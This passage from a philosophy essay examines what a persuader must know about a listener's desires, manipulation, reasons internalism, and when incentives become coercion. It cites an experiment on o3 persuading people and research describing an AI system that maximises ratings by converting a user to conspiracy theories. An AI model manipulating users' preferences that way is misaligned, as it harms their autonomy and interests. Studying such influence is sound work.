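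When people took the bot's place, o3 needed to know much less about the listener's values. In one experiment, Moore and colleagues assigned values to human listeners and paid them a bonus for choosing well by those values. o3 persuaded 51 per cent of them without seeing the values, although it asked fewer than one question every two games. People volunteered information about their values that the bot had not, for example by asking which proposal would do most for the environment. In the last experiment, the listeners used their own values, and o3 succeeded in 43 per cent of games when it couldn't see those values and 94 per cent when it could. The 94 per cent figure comes from only 18 games, and the difference was no longer statistically significant when the researchers relaxed their rules for excluding games.

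A speaker can therefore influence someone without knowing their desires, but may be unable to tell whether the influence has done that person any good.

### How much the persuader has to know

Knowledge of another person's desires comes in grades, and the argument's conclusion doesn't say which grade a persuader needs.

| What the persuader knows | What it allows with Ann and Ben | When it is needed |
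|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the listener's desires | Stating all the facts, if there is room | Enough for reasons that everyone has, on any theory that accepts such reasons |
| A list of possible concerns | Choosing facts that cover both cost and safety | On any theory, if the persuader selects the facts and the listener weighs them |
| The listener's present weights | Telling Ann to reject the plan and Ben to approve it | To recommend a decision, on a proportionalist theory of present desires |
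| The listener's idealised weights | Telling each of them what they would decide after correcting their mistakes | To recommend a decision, on theories such as Williams's |

An externalist who recommends a decision needs to know the correct weights. If these are the same for everyone, as in the equal-weights version of the example, Ann's own weights are at most evidence of them. But the correct weights often differ between people. A patient who hates feeling sick has more to lose from chemotherapy than one who hardly minds it, so the adviser has to learn about such attitudes too. Schroeder's adviser is in a mixed position, because which reasons exist depends on the listener's desires, but the weight of those reasons doesn't depend on how strong the desires are.

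A list of someone's concerns is much easier to get than the weights they give them. It can come from experience of people in general, and making it too long does no harm beyond taking up space. It is also less dangerous than the weights in the wrong hands, though by less than it seems. A dishonest adviser who wanted the plan approved would need to know only that the two savings count in its favour. The weights become useful to such an adviser when leaving out the risk would arouse suspicion, because the adviser then needs to know how much risk Ann will tolerate.

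Idealised weights are the hardest to find out, and a test for nudges shows why observation alone can't reveal them. A nudge changes how a choice is presented without changing the options, for example by listing healthy food first on a menu. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein proposed that a nudge is legitimate if the people it affects would judge themselves better off afterwards. In *Nudging for changing selves*, Pettigrew (2022) interprets this as the judgement they would make if they had all the relevant evidence, plenty of time to reflect and no irrational habits of thought.

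In one of Pettigrew's examples, a saver puts £140 a month into a pension and could increase this to £200. The saver would enjoy the extra money more after retirement than now, but cares little about that distant future. Whether a nudge towards £200 passes the test depends on whether it is irrational to care so little about the future, and theorists disagree about this. Pettigrew asks whether the nudger's theory or the saver's should decide. A pension adviser who knew all the saver's present attitudes would still have to decide which of them were mistakes. In this respect, a Humean who idealises desires is no better off than an externalist.

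A persuader can understand someone's considered values accurately and still persuade them dishonestly. Gorin describes a severely depressed patient who finds it hard to make the choice that fits their own considered judgement, so the doctor words the options to get them to make it. Gorin thinks the doctor manipulates the patient but does nothing wrong.

### Influence that changes the desires

So far, the adviser has chosen what to tell Ann without changing her weights. Suppose now that he talks to her about the company's debts until the weight she gives to cost rises from 0.2 to 0.3. On all the facts, the plan now scores +0.6, so she should approve it, though by her earlier weights she should reject it. Anyone using a desire-based test has to decide which weights count. If the later ones do, the adviser has made his recommendation correct by making Ann agree with it. If only the earlier ones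 count, it is hard to see how anyone could legitimately bring another person to care about something new.

This may already happen in ordinary persuasion. In the experiment where people used their own values, o3 succeeded in 66 per cent of games overall. Moore and colleagues calculated that what it said would have persuaded a bot with the same values in only 12 per cent of them. They suggest that persuaders changed how much people cared about things like safety and speed. But the researchers estimated those values from a short survey, so some of the gap may come from poor measurement.

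Judging by later desires has odd results. In Pettigrew's example, somebody prefers to remain childless but knows that, after adopting a child, they would almost certainly prefer being a parent. If the government nudges this person into adopting, they will be glad of it, and the nudge will pass Thaler and Sunstein's test, but only because it changed what they value. L. A. Paul and Sunstein had already raised this problem. Pettigrew argues that requiring approval both before and after the nudge doesn't solve it, and he looks for a test that takes account of the person's values at different times.

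Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, examine the same problem for AI systems that can change what their users want. They compare eight ways of deciding whose evaluation counts and find flaws in all of them. In one example, a man rates being shown conspiracy theories at −100, but at +100 once they have convinced him. A system that adds up his ratings as he gives them does best by converting him if it runs for three or more rounds, because the later gains outweigh the initial loss. A system that uses his initial attitudes instead will leave him alone. But if he already believed the theories at the start, it would keep him believing them, even if he later had doubts.

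A person's initial attitudes can also favour changes that they will regret. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case of Parfit's about a man whose greatest ambition is to be a poet, though he would hate the life once he had it. An assistant that followed his initial ambition would encourage him to become a poet and then to remain one. A stricter rule would allow influence only if the person would prefer it to no influence under every set of attitudes they might come to have. That would protect the man from the conspiracy theories, but it would often rule out any influence.

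Carroll and colleagues also observe that a different story with the same numbers can make the influence look desirable. So knowing what someone wants before and after a change, and how much, may not be enough to tell whether the change was legitimate. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) similarly argues that when people's moral judgements shift over time, developers need to understand why their preferences change before deciding which changes an AI system should follow. One requirement in *Constructive Alignment* (2026) is that a person should endorse the course of events, judged by the preferences they have at the end. This gives weight to second thoughts, but on its own it would also allow someone to be successfully converted to conspiracy theories.

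On Williams's theory, new desires count if a sound deliberative route leads to them from what the person already cares about. If Ann, who is already loyal to her colleagues, comes to care more about cost because she learns that the company's debts threaten their jobs, her new weights are a fair basis for judging the advice. They would not be a fair basis if the adviser had simply repeated the word "debt" until it frightened her. The childless person is a harder case, because the bond with a child comes from living with the child and not from deliberation. Williams would allow the person to deliberate by vividly imagining that life, but this might bring them only part of the way to the bond.

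Ashton and Franklin would ask what people think about their own preferences. One of them dislikes mushrooms but wishes he liked them, because he feels he is missing out. He would presumably welcome a recommender system that changed his taste, while someone else might resent the same change. People also care about how their preferences change, and may be happy to change through learning but not through someone's hidden efforts. A persuader who wanted to respect all this would need to know even more than the listener's idealised weights. Ashton and Franklin suggest asking for consent before making a recommendation that is likely to change someone's preferences. They concede that a system could still manipulate people by first changing what they think about their own preferences and then obtaining their consent.

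An externalist can ask instead whether the new desire is for something worth wanting. The answer is clear if Ann comes to weigh cost and safety correctly, though she could still have been persuaded dishonestly. The answer is unclear for the childless person. Life as a parent and life without children may both be well worth living, and if Scanlon is right, people have good reason to choose only among the worthwhile lives that appeal to them. Parenthood doesn't appeal to this person now but will after the adoption, so an externalist who agrees with Scanlon also has to decide whether the present or the later attitude counts.

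## Reasons the listener cannot accept and reasons the speaker does not believe

A persuader can know exactly what a listener wants and still be unsure what it would be honest to say. The speaker may believe that the cruel husband has a reason to treat his unhappy wife better, though perhaps nothing anyone could say about her unhappiness would ever move him. A crowd of believers, on the other hand, might respond at once to a verse of Scripture that the speaker regards as legend.

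### Reasoning with people and managing them

Kate Manne thinks that if no conversation could bring the husband to care about his wife's unhappiness, it gives him no reason to treat her better. Her argument starts from P. F. Strawson's distinction between two stances we can take towards other people. As Brunero explains, someone who takes the "interpersonal stance" treats the other person as equipped and entitled to make their own decisions. Someone who takes the "objective stance" treats them as an object to manage, cure or work around. Manne then imagines a person's ideal adviser, a human being who has all the relevant information, reasons as well as anyone could, wishes the person well, and is better suited than anyone else to getting through to them. The argument goes roughly as follows:

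1. A reason for a person to do something is a consideration that their ideal adviser would be apt to cite in its favour while reasoning with them.
2. Reasoning with a person requires the interpersonal stance.
3. An adviser who presses a consideration that she knows could never move the person has abandoned that stance and is trying to manage them.
4. The ideal adviser knows what could move the person, so while she is reasoning with them she cites nothing that could not.
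5. Therefore a person has a reason to do something only if an ideal conversation of this kind would leave them at least somewhat motivated to do it.

Manne's condition is stricter than Williams's, which requires only a sound deliberative route. A contrary teenager might see the point of revising for an exam if left alone, but not after an adult has raised the subject. Williams could say the teenager has a reason to revise, while Manne might have to deny it.

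Manne (2011), in her doctoral thesis *Not by Reasons Alone*, combines this kind of internalism with values that don't depend on anyone's desires. She imagines an advice columnist who receives a letter from Vincent, a struggling painter of thirty-five. He wonders whether to go back to a respectable job, but says he cares only about painting and not at all about fame, money or comfort. On Manne's view, comfort is worth having whatever Vincent wants, but his indifference can cancel the reason it would otherwise give him. If he means what he says, the columnist should not count discomfort as a reason to give up painting. To advise him well, she would have to know what is worth having, as an externalist would, and also what Vincent could care about.

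Manne accepts that some wicked people have no moral reason to reform. She thinks this is part of what makes them wicked, since they are almost literally deaf to moral instruction.

### Bluff and browbeating

Williams had a similar suspicion about people who insist on external reasons. He compared claims about someone's reasons to advice that begins "If I were you", which takes the other person's point of view. Asarnow (2019), in *Internal Reasons and the Boy Who Cried Wolf*, treats this idea and Manne's as a single argument. On this argument, if Owen Wingrave's family go on telling him that he has a reason to join the army, they are bluffing at best and browbeating him at worst. ("Bluff" is Williams's word, and Asarnow thinks that "browbeating" comes from Elijah Millgram.)

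Bluff and browbeating are different faults. A bluff works only if the other player doesn't see through it. Owen might give in because his family's confidence makes him suspect that he has made a mistake he can't find. Browbeating can work even if he is sure he has made no mistake, because he wants the shouting to stop. So bluff resembles the trickery in some accounts of manipulation, and browbeating resembles the pressure in others. But a bluffer normally knows that the cards are bad, whereas Owen's family seem sincere. On Mills's account they aren't manipulating him, since they don't know that their reason is bad. The charge of bluff also assumes that there are no external reasons. If Owen really had a reason to honour his ancestors, his family would be telling him something true, even if they shouted it.

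*Moral Criticism and the Metaphysics of Bluff* (*Proceedings of the Aristotelian Society*, 2022) defends Williams's charge of bluff with rationalist arguments that he did not anticipate. It then uses similar arguments against the internal reasons Kantians believe in, and finally against the idea of acting for reasons at all. Someone who accepted all of these arguments could no longer tell honest advice from bluff.

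Asarnow uses a fable to raise a different difficulty. A shepherd boy has given so many false alarms that the villagers reasonably disbelieve him when a wolf does come. Given what they believe, checking on the flock makes no more sense to them than enlisting does to Owen. If advice has to start from the listener's own view, the villagers seem to have no reason to check. Williams and Manne would reject this conclusion, because they correct a person's factual mistakes, such as those of the man about to drink petrol, but not the person's values. Asarnow asks what justifies this difference, and argues that the available answers commit internalists to controversial claims about ethics or knowledge.

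The fable also casts doubt on step 3 of Manne's argument. Even if the boy knew that nobody would believe him, by shouting that there was a wolf he would be telling the villagers something they would want to know, not managing them. The fault would be in his earlier lies. Manne could reply that the villagers already want to protect their sheep, so an ideal adviser could convince them by proving that the wolf was there. Nothing comparable would work on the husband. But Manne would then be conceding that a speaker can honestly offer a reason that the listener won't accept from that speaker.

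Williams allowed one use of reason claims that are not yet true, and he called such claims "proleptic". A speaker may treat the husband as though he already had a reason to be kind, in the hope that this will help give him one. This can work if the husband wants the speaker's respect. An externalist can make the claim with a clear conscience because she thinks it is already true, whereas an internalist is saying something that may become true only because she said it.

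### True but useless

The natural reply to Manne is that a claim about reasons can be true even if there is no point in making it. As Brunero puts the externalist's case, the wife's needs are a reason for the husband to be nice to her, and the adviser leaves them out only because mentioning them would achieve nothing. People usually say what is relevant to a conversation and avoid pointless quarrels, so the adviser's silence needn't show that the reason doesn't exist. A reason can also go unmentioned because the husband is very considerate. Such a husband would find it distasteful even to list the advantages of being nice to his wife, and nobody has to tell him that her needs are a reason, but they still are one.

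Manne would say that this misses the point. On her approach, we understand what reasons are by looking at what people do when they reason together, so it makes no sense to say that someone has a reason if there would never be any point in offering it to them. Brunero therefore looks for objections that don't assume a claim about reasons can be true without being useful.

One objection concerns reasons for belief. Propaganda may have made someone so dogmatic that even an ideal adviser couldn't get them to accept the evidence on some subject. It would be odd to conclude that they have no reason to believe what the evidence supports, since dogmatism seems bad largely because it makes people insensitive to reasons they have. Manne can agree, because she limits her claims to reasons for action, but she then has to explain why being unable to accept a reason removes it when the reason is for action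 but not when it is for belief.

Brunero's other objection is that people reason about each other as well as with each other. He and his friend Alice might discuss the pros and cons of their friend Bernie going to UCLA, and they needn't leave out a consideration because it wouldn't impress Bernie. Brunero says that looking only at how people reason with Bernie is like watching only National League baseball, where pitchers had to bat at the time, and concluding that nobody can pitch without batting. Manne could answer that some of the pros and cons describe what would be good for Bernie, or good in general, and are not reasons for him. But Brunero and Alice treat these items as reasons too, because they weigh them with all the others to decide what Bernie ought to do.

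Hyun (2015), in *Internalism, Ideal Advisors and the Conditional Fallacy*, offers two direct counterexamples. Ms Introvert gets lonely, but any conversation exhausts her for weeks. She hasn't spoken to anybody for a long time, and her best friend from school is in town, so she has an excellent reason to call. But if an ideal adviser talked to her about it first, she would not want a second conversation at all. Mrs Prideful loses all her ordinary motives as soon as she meets someone far more rational than she is. When she is hungry, she has a reason to eat a snack, but talking to her ideal adviser would leave her too depressed to want one.

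Manne had considered a milder problem of this kind. The man with the glass of petrol has a reason to find out what is in it, but once the adviser has told him, he no longer wants to find out. Manne divides the conversation into smaller ones. The adviser can first ask whether he would like to know what he is drinking, and at that point he would. Hyun replies that even the shortest conversation exhausts Ms Introvert. Manne might do better to ignore the side effects of talking and ask only whether the content of the advice would motivate her. Ms Introvert would then still have her reason, but the theory would be less about conversation and more like Williams's.

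Hyun also thinks that Manne has the explanation backwards. Reasons are closely connected to reasoning with people, but perhaps only because reasoning with someone consists in helping them recognise something as a reason. This seems right, but it is compatible with part of Manne's argument. Even if the husband has a reason to be kind, a sister-in-law who tells him so for the fiftieth time, knowing that he will never see it, is no longer helping him recognise anything. She may have other honest purposes, such as standing up for his wife or speaking for the benefit of the children in the next room. But if she expects him to give way out of weariness, she is trying to manage him, whichever theory of reasons is true.

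Shame is a harder case than weariness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on manipulation suggests that if someone plans to do something seriously immoral, making them feel guilty about it may not be manipulation. The husband might even begin to see what is wrong through his guilt.

Sinclair (2017), in *Reasons Internalism and the Function of Normative Reasons*, takes from W. D. Falk a useful distinction between guiding and goading. Speakers guide people when they draw attention to features of the situation that are there whether or not anybody demands anything, and goad them when they rely on emotive language or on the demand itself. Sinclair thinks the function of claims about reasons is to guide people to new motives. He considers Russ Shafer-Landau's example of a torturer who enjoys his work and whom no such claim could move. On his view, telling the torturer that the victim's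 pain is a reason to stop is in one respect out of place, because it can't do what such claims are for. This is weaker than Manne's conclusion that the torturer has no reason to stop.

### Knowing when to stop

Unlike an ideal adviser, ordinary speakers rarely know in advance what will move someone, and discussion can change people in unexpected ways. In one of Sinclair's examples, three members of an academic department discuss whether to mark students' work anonymously. Elke opposes the idea because it would damage the rapport between teachers and students. By the end she supports it because her colleagues' points about bias have changed her priorities, not because she has decided that it would be good for rapport. Someone who had studied her priorities beforehand might have concluded that talking to her was useless.

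Manne recognises this difficulty. She thinks we should often presume that people can respond to reasons until we come close to knowing that they can't. If she is right, her limit will seldom stop an honest persuader from stating the reasons and seeing whether the listener responds. The persuader has to notice when repeating a reason has turned into pressure, but doesn't need a complete model of the listener's values.

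### Conversion

McDowell thought that it might take something like a conversion to make the husband see his wife's unhappiness as a reason. Manne is inclined to exclude conversion from reasoning with someone, because she thinks a conversation that converts a person is no longer a conversation. But some influence of this kind doesn't seem manipulative. In an example of Millgram's that Sinclair quotes, somebody directs a reader who grew up on light verse to a poem by Yeats. He discovers that poems can do something he had never imagined, and he wants to read more poetry like it. No argument from his old tastes would have led him there, because part of what he learned was how to value what he was reading. Whoever recommended the poem changed his desires without reasoning with him.

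In the same way, a friend might get the husband to spend a month looking after his sick mother, hoping that he will begin to notice what his wife does and how little thanks she gets. If McDowell is right, this could bring him to see a reason that was there all along. It would also pass Klenk's test, provided the friend chose it because it might help the husband see that reason. The friend would need to be right about the reason and have some idea of what kind of experience might help him see it, but wouldn't need to find a desire that kindness would serve.

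Bad conversions can feel the same as good ones. Matthew Bedke holds that an ideally rational person would be sensitive to the legitimate pressure of other people's views about what to do. He uses this to explain why Andy, who cares nothing for the strangers in a burning building, has a reason to pull a nearby fire alarm. Sinclair asks which other people count. Suppose Andy lives contentedly in a totalitarian state that wants to get rid of people like those in the building. The pressure around him would then make him less willing to pull the alarm. Bedke can't answer that only people who see the real reasons count, because he wants to explain Andy's reasons by what would move Andy, not the other way round. An externalist can give that answer, but an externalist in the ruling party would give it too.

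In *Values, Reasons, and the Theory of Persuasion* (1996), Williams considered a different way to separate good influence from bad. He suggested that a deliberative route may be sound only if other people could lead a person along it through legitimate help rather than manipulation. This fits the reader of Yeats, who could close the book at any time. But if we define manipulation as influence that fails to track reasons, the test becomes circular, because we would need to know what counts as manipulation before we could work out a person's reasons. To escape the circle, we would have to identify some manipulation without mentioning reasons, for instance by its secrecy or pressure.

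### A reason that disappears

Conversion may bring a person to see a reason that argument cannot show them. Schroeder gives an example of a reason that a person cannot learn of without losing it. Nate loves successful surprise parties but can't stand unsuccessful ones. If people are waiting in the living room to surprise him, that seems to be a reason for him to go in. But if anyone tells him about the party, it will no longer be a surprise, and he will no longer have that reason to go in.

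The example is a problem for every theory on which a reason must be able to move a person who deliberates well. Some philosophers therefore deny that Nate has a reason to go in. Discussing a similar example, Kieran Setiya suggested that the party gives him a reason to be glad if he goes in, but not a reason to go. Hille Paakkunainen objects that if Nate ought to go in, as is supposed, he could do so only by accident, however wise and well informed he was. Brunero answers that the same is true in other cases. If someone's glass contains an undetectable poison, they ought not to drink it, and only luck will stop them. He also compares Nate with Kate, who loves successful surprise parties and doesn't mind spoiled ones. If both walk in and have a wonderful time, it is hard to believe that Kate did what she ought to have done and Nate did not, merely because Nate would have stayed away if someone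 had spoiled the surprise.

A friend could deliberately get Nate to go into the living room by asking him to fetch her coat, which really is there. He would then do what he has good reason to do, but for a different reason, as she intends. Renzo's definition of manipulation mentions people who do the right thing for the wrong reason, so it may count her request as manipulation, though of a kind that hardly anybody would mind.

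Nate's friend can't just state the facts, as a film warning does. She has to judge for him, so she has to know what he likes. If Nate hated all surprise parties, the same request would lead him into an evening he had good reason to avoid. She could have asked him months earlier how he felt about surprise parties, and his answer would have come close to consent. If she didn't know his tastes, her request wouldn't reliably serve his reasons, even if she meant well.

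In another example, originally Robert Johnson's, a man believes that he is James Bond. His delusion is an excellent reason for him to see a psychiatrist, but it seems unable to move him, because if he recognised it he would no longer be deluded. (Brunero notes that this argument is not quite conclusive, since people may be able to hold inconsistent beliefs.) Suppose his sister tells him that the Secret Service sends all its agents for a psychiatric examination, and he goes. He accepts the consideration she offers, and it leads him to do what he has reason to do, but it counts in favour of his going only if he is a secret agent, and she knows that he is not.

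### Quoting Scripture to believers

Gorin's case Election raises the same problem in politics. Jones, a presidential candidate, needs the votes of religious conservatives. He regularly invokes Scripture when defending his platform, although he is very sceptical about God and the truth of Scripture. He expects the voters to conclude that he is like them and to take this as a reason to vote for him.

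Jones's appeal to what the voters care about meets a desire-based standard only if that standard leaves their false beliefs uncorrected. They want a president who shares their faith, and Jones doesn't share it, so voting for him would not serve that desire. They are like the man in Williams's example who wants gin and mistakes petrol for it. Jones's appeal therefore fails any standard that corrects factual mistakes, whether or not the standard makes reasons depend on desires.

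The case is harder if the voters care only about policy. Suppose Jones correctly argues that Scripture commands care for the poor and that his tax plan would provide it, and suppose the voters want to live by Scripture. On the simplest Humean theory, he has given them a reason, since his plan would promote something they want. On Williams's theory, it matters whether their wish to live by Scripture depends on a false belief, such as the belief that God inspired it. Jones probably thinks it does. If he also accepts Williams's theory, he should conclude that he isn't offering them a reason. An externalist might say that poor people's need is the real reason, and that Jones has left it out because the voters find Scripture more persuasive.

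Keith Dowding, a political theorist who writes about power and persuasion, proposes that persuaders should not use reasons they don't themselves accept. This rule of sincerity would stop Jones, and it has the advantage that speakers need to know only their own beliefs to follow it. Jones can't plead that he misjudged his audience, because the rule doesn't require him to know what his listeners desire.

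Bradley hates dancing, but he can still sincerely offer Ronnie the dancing at the party as a reason to go. A sensible version of the rule would therefore take "accept" to mean that speakers believe what they offer is a reason for the listener, even if it is not a reason for them. But this version may permit Jones's appeal to Scripture. If he accepts the simplest Humean theory, he can sincerely think that a verse gives believers a reason to support his tax plan, though it gives him none.

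The voters would probably still feel cheated if they found out what he thinks of the verse. When a politician quotes Scripture without comment, people assume that he believes it. They may trust his reading of it more than an outsider's, and so check it less carefully. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry describes a view of manipulation, defended by Radim Belohrad, that fits this complaint. On this view, people can see an influence without seeing the intention behind it, and they are less likely to scrutinise what they hear when the intention is hidden.

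### Arguing openly from another person's premises

If Jones's conduct is objectionable because he hides his disbelief, he could avoid the objection by admitting it. John Rawls described a way to do this, which he called reasoning from conjecture, in *The Idea of Public Reason Revisited* (1997). Speakers argue from what they take to be their listeners' religious or secular doctrines, to show that those doctrines allow a reasonable political view the listeners thought was ruled out. Rawls required speakers to be open about what they are doing and to say that they don't assert the premises themselves. Micah Schwartzman later defended the practice in *The Ethics of Reasoning from Conjecture* (2012).

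If Jones conjectured openly, he would tell the voters that he doesn't share their faith, but that he thinks their own Scripture supports his tax plan. Read strictly, Dowding's rule forbids even this, since Jones still uses a premise he rejects. That seems too strict, because Jones asserts only that if Scripture has authority, it supports the plan, and he believes that. Philosophers argue this way whenever they show an opponent that the opponent's own view has a surprising consequence.

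Openness also makes the speaker's ignorance less dangerous. To reason from conjecture, a speaker has to judge what other people believe and value, and an outsider can easily get a religious tradition wrong. If a candidate admits that he is an outsider, voters know to check what he says and can correct him. But this admission doesn't excuse Jones from looking at the rest of the book. If he knows of verses that count against his plan and deliberately leaves them out, he resembles Breakey's Anna, who hid facts from Bob because she thought they would mislead him.

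Disowning a premise is also not enough. In Lucrative Suicide, James could tell Jacques that he thinks a life without God can be well worth living, and then present his arguments against God's existence anyway. This might make Jacques think again, but if it didn't, James would still be exploiting what he believes is a fatal mistake. Rawls's speakers differ from James because they think other people have good reason to accept the conclusion, and they use borrowed premises to remove an obstacle to accepting it. So a speaker who argues from conjecture should believe the conclusion on other grounds and be willing to say what they are.

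The husband's sister-in-law could try the same thing. She believes his wife's unhappiness is reason enough for him to change, but he can't see that. She can say so once, then point out that he wants peace at home and won't get it by behaving as he does. To do this she has to know something he cares about, but she doesn't have to pretend it matters most. If he becomes kinder only for the sake of a quiet life, he will be doing the right thing for a poor reason. Her approach is hard to see as manipulation on Renzo's definition, since she has told him the better reason and has not interfered with any effort he made to respond to it.

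## When an incentive counts as improper pressure

If the sister-in-law can't find anything the husband already cares about, she can change his situation instead. She might offer him £500 for every month in which he treats his wife decently, or threaten to tell his employer how he behaves at home. Either would give him a new reason to change, and he would be foolish to ignore it. A reason-based standard alone would therefore seem to permit both the bribe and the threat.

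### Creating a reason

In *Reason-Giving and the Law*, Enoch describes three ways of giving a person a reason. The first is to point out a reason the person already had. Enoch imagines that he is about to tell a colleague what he thinks of him when someone reminds him how the scene would affect the atmosphere in their department. The second, which Enoch calls "triggering" a reason, is to change the facts so that a reason the person already had applies to something new. A grocer who raises the price of milk gives her customers a reason to buy less of it, because they already had a reason to save money. The third is to make a request. If Enoch asks you to read his draft, you have a reason to read it because he asked. Requests seem different from triggering, but Enoch concludes that they are a special kind of it, in which the speaker wants you to recognise that he is trying to give you a reason,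 and wants that recognition to play a part in your decision.

Threats and bribes trigger reasons in the same way the price of milk does. Enoch points out that the threat "If you don't do this, I will kill you" gives you the same reason as a kind stranger's warning that somebody else will kill you if you don't do it. In an example he borrows, the young son of a brutal dictator "orders" you to do something, and if you disobey, his father will be angry enough to hurt innocent people. The boy has no authority over you, but you now have a strong reason to do what he wants.

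Humeans and externalists can agree that a robber's threat gives his victim a reason to hand over her wallet. A Humean can say it does so because she wants to live, and an externalist can say it does so because her life is worth living. This agreement doesn't help explain why the threat is improper pressure, and neither do most accounts of manipulation that rely on good reasons. The robber hasn't disguised a bad reason as a good one, as Mills requires for manipulation, and the victim responds well to her reasons when she gives him the wallet.

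If the reason-based standard allowed only influence that points out existing reasons, it would rule out the robber, but also wages and prices. *Manipulation in the Enrollment of Research Participants* (Mandava and Millum, 2013) gives the example of Mudit, who offers Frank twenty dollars to wash his car. Frank had no reason to wash it before, and Mudit doesn't wrong him by giving him one.

Joseph Raz held that manipulation, unlike coercion, leaves a person's options alone and corrupts the way they choose among them. But people also use the word for some ways of changing options. Noggle (2021), in *Manipulation in Politics*, discusses Joel Rudinow's example of a man called Smith, who asks a psychiatric clinic to admit him after a fight with his wife. The admitting officer refuses because the clinic is overburdened. Smith announces that he will climb the water tower and make such a scene that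 the officer will have to admit him. Half an hour later, the police bring him back and recommend a night's observation. Smith has deceived the police into thinking he is a suicide risk, but the officer knows exactly what he is doing and has no workable alternative to admitting him. Noggle calls this "situational" manipulation. Legislators do something similar when they add an amendment that makes a bill so unappealing that its own supporters vote it down, which may be the best choice available to them.

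### Worse off than what?

A threat and an offer can have the same form: the speaker will bring about some consequence if, and only if, the other person acts in a certain way. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on coercion points out, "Your money or your life" might come from a robber or from a company selling a life-saving drug. The usual way to tell threats from offers is to compare the consequence the recipient likes less with a baseline, the situation the recipient would otherwise be in. A robber is making a threat because he will hurt a passer-by who refuses, and she would not normally be hurt for keeping her wallet. A holiday salesman is making an offer because a customer who refuses gets no holiday, and he wasn't going to get a free one anyway.

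Robert Nozick's paper *Coercion* (1969), which started most of the modern debate, described the baseline as the normal or expected course of events. "Expected" can mean either what we predict or what morality requires, and Nozick gave two examples where these differ. In the first, an owner beats his slave every morning, regardless of what the slave has done. One day he promises to skip the next beating if the slave does a certain task. This is an offer compared with what usually happens, but a threat compared with what ought to happen. In the second, a dealer who normally sells an addict a dose for $20 says he will sell it only if the addict also does something disagreeable. This is a threat compared with what usually happens, but if the dealer ought not to supply drugs at all, he is not withholding anything he ought to provide.

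Nozick thought that both proposals are threats. When the two baselines differ, he used the one that the recipient prefers. The slave would rather not be beaten, and the addict would rather get his dose on the usual terms. The dealer therefore needs to know something about what the addict wants to know whether he is making a threat or an offer. If the addict longs to quit and wishes the dealer would disappear, the same words seem to be an offer on Nozick's rule. It may also matter whether we consider his craving or his settled wish to be free of it, which is the problem that endorsed desires raised for theories of reasons.

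Michael Gorr asked why the recipient's preferences should matter only when the baselines differ, and proposed letting them decide in every case. But most workers would prefer to be paid for doing nothing, and compared with that, an employer who threatens to dismiss anyone who doesn't work makes them worse off. Gorr added restrictions to exclude such cases, although the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion* suggest that they don't exclude all of them. He also accepted the surprising result that if Jones strongly disapproves of Smith's watching television and Smith offers to stop for a fee, Smith's proposal is coercive.

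Alan Wertheimer relied on rights instead. On his theory, a proposal is a threat if refusing it would leave someone worse off than they ought to be, which often means that the speaker proposes to violate their rights. It coerces them only if they also have no reasonable choice but to give in. This explains the contrast in Kiener's *Coercion* between an employer who says "Fulfil your duties at work or I will fire you" and one who says "Sleep with me or I will fire you". Both employees might dread losing their jobs equally. An employer can see that only the second proposal is illegitimate without knowing how much the employees dread it, but does need to know what their contracts require.

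The rights test gives uncertain results where people disagree about rights. Someone in a boat might demand an enormous sum to rescue a drowning swimmer, even though the rescue would be easy and safe. The demand is a threat if the swimmer has a right to be rescued, and an offer if not. In *Coercive Wage Offers*, Zimmerman (1981) raises a more general objection, based on the long dispute between socialists and defenders of free markets over whether employers coerce workers who must take a bad job or starve. If coercion depends on rights, the two sides would have to settle who is entitled to what before they could answer that question, and by then the answer would no longer interest anyone.

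Zimmerman thinks that coercion is wrong, when it is, because it makes people less free, and that we can explain this by what they want. The robber's victim does what she most wants to do once she has to choose. What she didn't want was to have to choose between her money and her life. Let A be the action the speaker demands, T the consequence he threatens, and u the value that the recipient puts on an outcome. Zimmerman says that a threat coerces only if

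u(A and not T) − u(not A and T) ≥ n,

where n is some threshold above zero. The gap is huge for the robber's victim. For someone who hears "Your money or I'll tie your shoelaces together", it is presumably negative, since keeping the money and having tied laces is the better outcome. Zimmerman has no clear view about a threat to throw ink on a $200 white blazer unless its owner hands over $199.

He also considers somebody with a pathological fear of tied shoelaces, and leaves open whether to judge by this person's preferences or a rational person's. Serena Olsaretti avoids the choice by using an objective list of needs. On her account, as Kiener explains it, a threat coerces someone if carrying it out would make them unacceptably worse off, judged by that list. Applying this test doesn't require knowing the person's preferences, though freedom from a phobia severe enough to ruin someone's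 health might belong on the list.

All of these tests start with the situation of the person who receives the proposal. *Of Theories of Coercion, Two Axes, and The Importance of the Coercer* calls such accounts "coercee-focused". Scott Anderson prefers to start with the coercer. He thinks that one person coerces another by using a large difference in power to limit what the other can do, so an observer would look at the robber's gun before asking what the victim wants.

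Comparing a proposal with a baseline can also miss improper pressure when nobody makes a threat. In Joel Feinberg's example, a millionaire offers to pay for the treatment that will save a poor woman's child, but only if she has sex with him. He didn't make the child ill, and if she refuses, she will be where she was before the offer. Feinberg calls the offer coercive because her only alternative to accepting is unbearable. Zimmerman accepts that offers can be coercive, but only if the person making the offer is also actively keeping the other from something better, as when an employer offers a poorly paid job to someone he is preventing from finding work elsewhere.

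### How hard it is to say no

Ruth Faden and Tom Beauchamp judge an offer by whether the particular person receiving it welcomes it and can easily resist it. Whoever makes the offer therefore needs to know a good deal about that person, because a sum that one patient would hardly notice might overwhelm another. Mandava and Millum object that Faden and Beauchamp provide no criteria for deciding when manipulation controls someone enough to invalidate their consent. They suggest that a threat invalidates consent when we would no longer hold the person responsible for giving in, which is roughly when the person has no reasonable alternative. A cashier who empties the till for an armed robber has done nothing wrong, but we would expect him to refuse if the robber only threatened to splash his shoes.

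Kligman and Culver count an incentive as coercive if it is so strong that we couldn't reasonably expect any rational person to resist it. Which incentives meet this standard depends on what rational people have in common, though the standard seems to avoid the need to know the individual. Manne's painter Vincent, who cares nothing for money, could easily turn down a fortune. On many Humean theories he may be fully rational, and so may someone who would sooner die than betray a friend. If so, there is hardly any incentive that every rational person would accept. An externalist can reply that a fully rational person would at least see what a fortune or a life is worth, though the externalist might also think that loyalty is worth dying for. If Kligman and Culver only meant most rational people, someone using an incentive would need to know whether the target was typical.

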